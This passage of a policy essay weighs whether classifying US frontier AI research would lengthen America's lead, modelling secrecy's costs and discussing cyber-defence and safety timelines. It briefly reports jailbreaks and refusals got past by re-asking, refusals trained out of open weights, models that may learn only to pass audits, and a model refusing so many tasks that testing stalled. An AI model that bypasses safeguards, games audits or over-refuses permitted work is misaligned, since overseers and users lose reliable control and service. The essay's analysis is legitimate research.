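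These are export controls rather than classification, so Chinese labs could keep learning from each other. If the rules discouraged them from publishing, American labs would lose a source of ideas, and so would the smaller Chinese labs that rely on papers from other labs in China.

In the United States, the clearest recent restriction on AI methods came from a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on Anthropic's internal data and found that progress there had sped up. Before METR published the assessment in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

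Without needing a secrecy law, Anthropic let a few outsiders see the evidence on agreed terms and kept it from everyone else, much as a clearance system does. The public has to trust METR's reading of data that other researchers can't check. Anthropic's staff can still leave for a rival with much of this knowledge in their heads, and a contract gives the company less power to stop them than classification would give the government.

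## How many months could classification add?

Classifying AI research would delay rivals, but it would also slow the researchers who had to keep the secrets. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for officials who classify information for the US Department of Energy, advises them to weigh an adversary's delay against the delay to their own country's advances. A simple model does this in months:

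net gain = (lag with secrecy − lag without it) − (fractional slowdown × months of secrecy)

Take an illustrative example. A rival would normally match the leader's next capability after five months. The government classifies the leader's research for the twelve months beforehand, and the rival arrives in month 8 instead. But clearances and other restrictions slow the leader by 10 percent, so it reaches the capability 1.2 months late. The net gain is

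(8 − 5) − (0.10 × 12) = 1.8 months

Month 0 is when the leader would have reached the capability without secrecy. With secrecy, the leader reaches it in month 1.2 and the rival in month 8, so the lead is 6.8 months instead of 5.

Different inputs can easily turn the gain into a loss. This table gives the net gain in months after a year of secrecy:

| Delay to the rival | Leader slowed by 5% | Leader slowed by 10% | Leader slowed by 25% |
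|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

How long the secrecy lasts matters as much as how much it slows the leader. If secrecy delays the rival by three months and slows the leader by 10 percent, the leader's gain disappears after 30 months.

That limit applies if secrecy delays the rival only once, by protecting a single discovery. Secrecy that covered each new discovery would keep delaying it. In the example, the rival loses three months in twelve, or 25 percent of its speed, while the leader loses 10 percent. If both continued at those speeds, the lead would grow by another 1.8 months every year. Lasting secrecy increases the lead only if it slows the rival by a larger fraction than it slows the leader.

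Classification delays the leader by 1.2 months even if the secret leaks. If a leak has probability p and would eliminate the rival's three-month delay, the expected gain is 3 × (1 − p) − 1.2 months, which is negative once p exceeds 60 percent.

The formula may make secrecy look worse than it is, because it assumes that the rival works to its own timetable. If the rival only copied the leader's releases, any delay to the leader would also delay the rival, so slowing the leader would not shrink the lead.

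### Which routes can classification close?

A rival arrives by the fastest route open to it, and classification closes only some of the routes:

| Route | Classification | Securing files and computers | Withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is possible | Only if the lab also hides the result | No | Helps |
| Papers | Yes | No | No |
| Released weights | No | No | Yes |
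| Staff who move or talk | Largely | No | No |
| Distillation | No | No | Yes |
| Theft of methods | Partly, through vetting and penalties | Partly | No |
| Theft of weights | Partly, through vetting and penalties | Largely | No |
| Independent discovery | No | No | No |

Closing off papers would gain little, because the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, according to *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Classification would mainly increase the penalties for staff who share secrets. An engineer who describes a training method to a friend at another lab now risks being fired or sued, but would risk prison if the method were classified.

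Suppose, again for illustration, that distillation would get the rival there in month 5, talk and hiring in month 6, stolen methods in month 7 and its own research in month 8. Suppose also that only classification slows the leader, by the same 1.2 months:

| Measures in force | Fastest route still open | Lag in months | Net gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Distillation | 5 | – |
| Classification | Distillation | 5 | −1.2 |
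| Withholding | Talk and hiring | 6 | 1.0 |
| Withholding and security | Talk and hiring | 6 | 1.0 |
| Withholding and classification | Stolen methods | 7 | 0.8 |
| All three | Independent discovery | 8 | 1.8 |

On these numbers, classification alone is a pure loss, since the rival can still distil the model. It is worthwhile only when added to both withholding and security, and even then it adds just 0.8 months. Those two measures also have costs. A lab that withholds its best model, for example, loses sales that would have paid for compute.

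In practice, the routes to reproducing a capability overlap. A rival can distil a model while a new hire explains how to run its reinforcement learning, so losing the hire would slow the rival even if it could still distil the model. Classification alone would probably delay a rival somewhat, but much less than if the lab also withheld its model.

### Why secrecy has to start early

Outsiders can infer some discoveries from the finished product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the think tank RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Other discoveries, such as a subtle training trick, may leave no visible sign. After OpenAI released o1-preview, classifying the idea behind it would have achieved almost nothing, but classifying the training recipe might still have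 helped.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that secrecy about a weapon is most valuable while a country is still developing it. The task force suggested reducing or cancelling classification once the weapon is in use, because by then many people know about it.

If the government in the example waits until the leader has released its model, the rival will already have most of what it needs, so secrecy will delay the rival by one month instead of three. If the leader then works under secrecy for a year, its next model will come 1.2 months late, which is more time than the policy gained.

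But a government that starts early has to guess which discoveries will matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Important ideas can also be compact. Experts at their workshop thought that something like the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through one overheard phone call. Classifying broadly would reduce the risk of missing such an idea, but it would also slow a great deal of research that never needed protection.

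### How much does secrecy slow research?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much classification would slow an AI lab. The 10 percent in the example is a hypothetical figure from Aschenbrenner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how protecting methods would burden researchers, but they don't quantify the burden. They define five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice and hardly affect researchers. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and researchers would notice its restrictions. The fifth should withstand an operation by 1,000 specialists with several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

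Protection at the top two levels would change how a lab works. It relies on compartmentalisation, or letting people see only the parts of the research they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of which could take years to prepare. They think protecting methods hurts productivity more than protecting weights does, because methods are spread across people, conversations and documents.

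*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how this would affect researchers. They would have to wait for approval before running some experiments or using some tools, see fewer results from other teams, and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They might not be free to use the lab's newest model in their own work, a restriction that matters more as models become better at research. Safety research could suffer most, because much of it involves probing the most capable models. The post still argues that these restrictions are worth accepting to protect a technology that could do extreme harm.

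Losing staff could cost more than any of these rules. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, according to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Suppose a tenth of the researchers leave, output falls in proportion, and the rules slow everyone else by 10 percent:

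total slowdown = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent

The net gain in the example then falls from 1.8 months to 0.7. If a quarter of the researchers leave, secrecy sets the leader back by a net 0.9 months. Output might fall less where compute limits the number of experiments more than staff do. But some of those who left would probably join foreign labs and take their knowledge with them, which would shorten the lag that secrecy was meant to lengthen.

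Researchers who stayed might have to wait for clearance. In 2004 a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon called the clearance process "glacially slow" (The Washington Times, 2004). Even a two- or three-month delay before a researcher could start work would be long compared with the gains in the example.

The historical evidence mostly comes from scientists who disliked secrecy. A 1946 report on American wartime research, quoted in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, concluded that secrecy had slowed production and "decreased our time advantage", because enemy scientists often discovered the same techniques independently. The Defense Science Board's task force credited the 1946 release of wartime research with greatly increasing America's lead in computers and microwave electronics. Computing would have grown quickly after the war anyway, so the release probably accounts for only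 part of the increase.

A congressional publication from 1952 put the cost of secrecy at up to half the cost of a classified development project. If a lab lost half its speed for a year, the example would result in a net loss of three months. But higher costs are a poor guide to how much time a lab would lose, and AI companies spend most of their money on compute, which doesn't need a security clearance.

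The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, because it was strictly compartmentalised and still built a bomb in a few years. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* says this was partly because the project had recruited most of the world's leading experts, who could exchange information inside it. A classified AI project that excluded many foreign researchers would lack this advantage. Even General Groves conceded to the Senate that scientists do better work when they know more about related fields, though he thought military security mattered more.

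Some kinds of secrecy hinder research much less than others. The physicist Leo Szilard campaigned in 1939 and 1940 to stop colleagues publishing their results on nuclear fission, yet OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history page, describes his outspoken opposition to the army's compartmentalisation. Under the voluntary ban on publishing, American fission researchers still shared results with each other, so the ban kept the results from Germany while doing little to hinder their own work.

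The Defense Science Board's task force also wanted to limit secrecy to where it was most useful, so it recommended leaving research and early development mostly open and protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. In AI, that might mean classifying the exact data mixture, settings and software of a large training run while letting researchers discuss general ideas. This would protect the details that a rival finds hard to reconstruct, and would probably slow the leader by less than 10 percent.

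### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that labs should secure their methods before anything else. He argues that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, with larger gains to come, so keeping several years of improvements secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he estimated that export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

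The essay also predicted that developers would run out of useful text to train on, and that the leading labs would find a way past this, perhaps with reinforcement learning or data written by models. A rival without the new methods could not overcome the shortage by buying more chips. Labs were already developing these methods, so protecting them was urgent years before protecting the weights of future models would be.

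The earlier formula for a follower's lag can turn a compute advantage into months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put recent growth at about threefold a year from better methods and fivefold from more training compute, which makes fifteenfold in all. If a rival's effective compute grows at the same rate,

extra lag in months = 12 × log(what the secret methods are worth in compute) / log(15)

| What the secret methods are worth | Extra lag |
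|---|---|
| 1.3 times the compute | 1.2 months |
| 3 times | 4.9 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 100 times | 20 months |

If Aschenbrenner is right about the value of methods, even a 25 percent slowdown would be worth accepting. But if a year of secret improvements is worth only a 1.3-fold increase in compute, the low estimate discussed earlier, a 10 percent slowdown for a year would cancel the gain.

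Aschenbrenner answers worries about the slowdown by arguing that keeping an edge at 90 percent speed is better than having no edge because rivals immediately steal everything. That is true, but Chinese labs have usually been months behind, so the fair comparison is between 90 percent speed with a longer lag and full speed with today's lag.

Aschenbrenner is more convincing on why labs won't do this by themselves. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown loses ground to its American competitors, while the benefit of keeping methods from China goes to the whole country. A rule covering every American lab would remove that disadvantage.

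Aschenbrenner argues that the secrets are also easier to keep than they look, since probably only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But unlike AI labs, trading firms don't sell competitors access to the models that make their money.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the German bomb project. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. In early 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, and with no published figure to check against, the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Withholding Fermi's measurements may have delayed the project by years, because the Germans did not correct Bothe's error. With many AI labs testing similar ideas, a wrong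 result at one is less likely to mislead the others for long.

Events since 2024 are hard to reconcile with the largest estimates. Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. Rivals have stayed within months of them, which could mean that the secrets did leak, or that they were never worth 10 to 100 times the compute. For reasoning models, the evidence supports the second explanation. DeepSeek already had its own training algorithm when o1-preview came out, so American secrecy could not have kept that breakthrough from China for long.

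### Can anyone keep secrets from a superpower?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that American labs could achieve security good enough to keep out a superpower such as China. Such security could take years of extreme effort, drive away foreign researchers and require moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. They argue that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack.

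They also think a secret national project would be dangerous. Their strategy relies on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power refrains from trying to dominate through AI because the others would sabotage the attempt. China could see a guarded research compound by satellite, take it for such an attempt and attack it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do want better security against terrorists and against employees who would publish a dangerous model out of conviction. They recommend vetting staff, giving fewer people access to model weights, and agreeing internationally not to release the weights of models that match expert virologists. These measures mostly protect finished models, and a company can take many of them without classifying its research.

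In the model, Hendrycks and colleagues' view of China amounts to a leak probability close to 100 percent. Secrecy then loses 1.2 months and gains nothing. But a theft that happens after four months still delays the rival by four months, and even a stolen method takes time to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it is of little use to a thief without enough compute, data and engineers. The size of Chinese labs' lag so far is also surprising if spying is as easy and useful as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

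The Defense Science Board's task force was also pessimistic. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and warned against relying on secrecy for vital information for more than one year. One year is very little for a weapon that takes a decade to build, but it is longer than almost every recent lag between AI labs. However, a secret might not last as long in a field with so many competing researchers.

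### Does compute matter more?

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather restrict chips than ideas. They call compute the dominant factor in AI performance and cite a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark results. Epoch AI likewise considers compute the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A correlation across models of very different sizes is weak evidence about two labs whose compute differs by a factor of ten or less, but the conclusion is still plausible, partly because labs also use a lot of compute for experiments.

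Secrecy could still matter, because better methods multiply the effect of whatever compute a lab has. By the formula above, losing access to methods equivalent to tripling its compute would delay a rival by about five months, whether it had as many chips as the leader or a tenth as many.

The better argument for controlling chips is that it barely slows the leader's own researchers. Officials can count and track chips, and an export ban doesn't stop anyone at an American lab from talking to a colleague. Chip companies lose sales, but the slowdown term in the model stays close to zero. If export controls and classification each delayed a rival by three months, export controls would give the leader the larger net gain.

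### Why past lags cannot settle it

All the lags measured so far come from a period when the US government did not classify frontier labs' training methods. Classification could lengthen a five-month lag to six months or to twelve.

The measured lags also include the effect of companies' existing secrecy, such as OpenAI's about o1. Classification would lengthen the lags only to the extent that government rules are stricter than a company's own, so it might add little for a lab that already guards its methods closely.

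We also couldn't measure the effect by classifying the research and watching how the lag changes. Chinese labs' access to chips would change over the same period, which could also affect the lag, and outsiders would no longer know when the leader reached each capability.

The leading labs could narrow the range with records they already have. When DeepSeek publishes a method that an American lab had already found and kept secret, that lab can see how long the secret lasted. Some of those methods may have leaked, so rivals might have taken longer to discover them independently. But if most of the methods stayed secret for only two or three months longer than the lab needed to put them to use, even strict classification would add little time.

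## What are a few months worth?

Suppose classification stretched a five-month lag to eight months. Whether the extra three months would justify the drawbacks of classification depends on how much AI improves in those months and what people do with the time.

### How much progress fits into a lag

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is a convenient unit for this. If it doubles every d months, a follower that is L months behind handles tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

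2^(L / d)

AI's time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same doubling time, 4.3 months, if 5 points correspond to one doubling and the frontier gains 14 points a year.

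At four months per doubling, a five-month lag is a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, in task length. When the leader's model succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, the rival's succeeds half the time on tasks of a little over four hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, which keeps the factor between 2.2 and 2.6. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them 2.3-fold in either direction. But such an error would shift the leader's and follower's horizons alike, so the ratio between them should change little.

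It is harder to say what a factor of 2.4 means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that the models went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the models with a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project.

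Everyday research is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with ones that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the measured ones. OpenAI's in-house horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, a rival delayed by five months trails by less than a factor of 2.4 in ordinary research work.

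### Is progress speeding up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The value of a lag is very sensitive to that range:

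| Speed compared with the old pace | Doubling time in months | What a five-month lag is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | a factor of 2.4 |
| 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 13 |

The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The table also assumes that 5 index points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

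Anthropic's public releases fit the faster pace. Fable 5 came out on 9 June with an ECI of about 162.5, and Fable 5.2 followed exactly five months later with 174. That gain of 11.5 points is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of 4.9. But Epoch AI refitted its index between the two releases, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased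 models are included.

A pseudonymous commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each lab sped up only once, when it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

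This would mean that METR measured a follower catching up, and that a factor of 2.4 is a better guide to the frontier than 5.7. The explanation fits the timing well, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. But catching up does not explain why METR's staff, who saw the internal data, attribute most of the current speed-up to AI. Both causes could also have contributed. A factor somewhere between 2.4 and 5.7 seems fairest for estimating the value of a lag.

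OpenAI's data on pretraining loss look more dramatic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

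It would be a mistake to put a sevenfold speed-up into the formula, which would make a five-month lag worth a factor of more than 400. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Broader measures of capability also don't show the same break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

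The break may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, the loss will not keep falling at that rate.

### Who gains when AI does the research?

If AI is behind much of the acceleration at Anthropic, its researchers are getting a great deal of help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by how efficiently a lab uses it. If growth in compute stays the same, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

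speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve from their internal models. Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence, but the two numbers come from different directions and roughly agree.

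A lab with such a model can pull ahead of one without it. Suppose the leader builds a model in month 0 that doubles its rate of progress, and keeps it in-house. A rival five months behind builds its own equivalent in month 5. By then, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the old pace. The rival now speeds up too, so it stays five months behind, but the gap in capability is twice what it was.

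The lag in months grows only if the rival gets a smaller speedup from its model than the leader did, as a lab with far less compute probably would. If the model makes the rival only 1.5 times as fast, the rival needs 6.7 months to make the progress that took the leader five, and the lag grows to 6.7 months.

Selling the model has the opposite effect. If the leader starts selling it in month 2 and the rival's engineers get the same benefit from it, the rival works at double speed from then on and catches up in month 3.5 instead of month 5. A lab that sells its best coding model therefore also helps its competitors' research. AI can also help a rival reconstruct a method from a few published hints, or test many candidate methods quickly, so the hints may become more valuable.

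This makes withholding a model more useful and mistakes in secrecy more harmful. In the earlier example, clearances and other restrictions delayed the leader by 1.2 months. At double speed, that delay loses as much progress as 2.4 months would at the old pace. A rule that kept many of the leader's researchers from using its newest model would set the leader back much more, because it would remove the cause of the speed-up.

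METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks. If each better model speeds up work on the next, a five-month lead could be worth far more in late 2027 than it is now. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but it depends on the assumption that the acceleration compounds.

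### Time for defenders

AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as a preparation window for cyber defence. While only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders can use them to find and fix it, and the models' developers can still block attackers from using them. The window closes when an open-weight model can find the same kind of flaw. In July, AISI measured this lag at four to seven months.

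Anthropic tried to make such a window with Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations, including the US government, because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. Other models followed:

| Model | Who could use it | Date | Days after the announcement |
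|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Customers | 23 April | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Customers, with added safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Anyone who downloads it | 4 November | 211 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Anyone who downloads it | 1 December | 238 |

How long the window lasted depends on what the attacker is trying to do. GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in hacking ability, so Anthropic's partners may have been the only ones with roughly that level of ability for as little as 16 days. But GPT-5.5 scored clearly lower than Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, so their advantage on that task may have lasted until June.

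Attackers who needed a model without safeguards had to wait until at least November. The wait may have been longer, because the two open-weight models in the table caught up on general tests, and a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general performance, as Kimi K3's did.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or requests that defeat a model's safeguards, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can at least fix these once it learns of them.

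Once the capability reaches open-weight models, it is usually cheaper too. AISI compared pairs of models with similar hacking ability on tasks that both could always solve. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who could afford one attempt in April might therefore afford dozens in November.

Seven months is plenty of time to search a major program for flaws and write the fixes, but getting everyone to install them takes longer. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Faster AI progress makes this worse, because the hospital's maintenance schedule stays the same while more new kinds of attack appear between updates.

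Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. But a small organisation that no lab would choose as a partner may only begin preparing once a capable open-weight model arrives.

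The window came from withholding the model, not from classification. Anthropic announced in April what the model could do, and governments issued warnings that organisations could act on. Classifying the capability might have kept some attackers unaware of it for longer, but a software company cannot fix a flaw that its engineers are not cleared to hear about. A secret programme would have to give security clearances to a great many defenders or tell them about each flaw without revealing how it was found.

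### Time for safety work

A developer can also use a lead to improve safety, by delaying its next model while it works out how to control the current one. In a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research sorted plans by how much time would be available. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

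| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes the American lead a security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without much government help | Two to nine months |
| D | A small group of employees at a company that will not slow down | Almost none |

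The measured lag between American and Chinese labs fits Plan C. Classification would be one way for a government to work towards Plan B, but it would have to add a lot of time. Even the largest net gain in the earlier table, 5.4 months, would extend a five-month lead to less than a year.

A single company may be unable to carry out Plan C. The plan depends on the company's lead over the closest developer that will not slow down, and the leading American labs are often only days or weeks apart. If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI would pass it. The American labs can use their lead over China only if they slow down together.

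OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one way to do that. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees problems with relying on loss. Labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems and which a limit on loss would not restrain. They could also use the pause to find better training methods, then advance quickly when it ended.

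A lab with five months could use a plan from an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which is designed for when time is short. The lab audits a model during training with many methods in parallel. If it finds signs of misalignment, it makes a quick guess at the cause, rewinds the later part of the training and tries again. It repeats this until the model passes, or until repeated failures of the same kind show that the approach isn't working.

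Auditing and retraining a model could plausibly fit into a few months, because the lab does not have to train a new base model, which alone might take three. If each round took a month, five months would allow five attempts. But the lab may only be training the model to pass the audits. A lab that discovered this in the fourth month would need a new idea, and no one can predict how long finding one would take.

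With so little time, a lab also has to choose when to pause. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* argues that under Plan C, a lab should probably accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages and save its time until just before it hands work over to AI systems. A lab that used up its whole lead on today's models would have no time left for the more dangerous ones. The exception is a lab whose methods for controlling its models stop working sooner than expected.

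AI could increase the amount of safety research done in those months by doing some of it itself. If it made safety researchers ten times as productive, they would do about four years' work in five months. But METR's November tests are a reason to doubt that safety work would speed up as much as capability work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is a large part of safety research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may also help less in safety research than in mathematics, because it is often unclear whether a safety method has worked.

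### What if the secret is safety research?

So far, slowing a rival has counted as a gain. That changes if the classified knowledge is about making models safe. Suppose a rival matches the leader's capability in month 5. The leader already knows how to keep such a model under control, but the method is classified, and the rival needs until month 12 to find it independently. Then

unprotected period = rival's date for the safety method − rival's date for the capability

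which is seven months. If the leader had published the method, the period would have been only as long as the rival took to adopt it. An AI system that escaped a Chinese developer's control would endanger Americans as well, so the leader has a selfish reason to publish.

The usual reply is that safety methods often make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it turned language models into assistants that people would pay for. A method that reliably stopped a model from cheating on its tasks would also make the model a better programmer. The leader would shorten the lag by publishing such a method.

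In METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of what Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors was also informative about risk. OpenAI, by contrast, published its pretraining loss. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. If the government had classified such data, neither lab could have published it, and a common limit based on loss would have been much harder to agree on.

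The overlap varies by method. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or a filter that blocks such requests, does little to help a rival build a better model. Mistral, for example, has released a small open-weight filter called Shieldstral that checks text and images against written rules. A technique that changes how a model learns is more likely to help a rival. A government that classified AI research could exempt such tests and filters without helping rivals much, and judge training techniques case by case, although an official in doubt would probably choose secrecy.

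Publication does not guarantee adoption. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. AISI also saw few refusals from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer software, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again.

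Ways of training a model to refuse have been public for years, so secrecy does not explain this difference. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Open weights make the problem worse, because users can train the refusals away. So these safeguards spread more slowly than capabilities even when the methods are public.

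Methods for keeping a model under its developer's control might spread faster. Refusals lose a developer customers, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers who avoid an attack. But even a developer that cares little about the rest of the world wants a model that does what the developer intends. SaferAI's results are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a rival would adopt a published control method. Classifying such a method would keep it from the developers most likely to use it.
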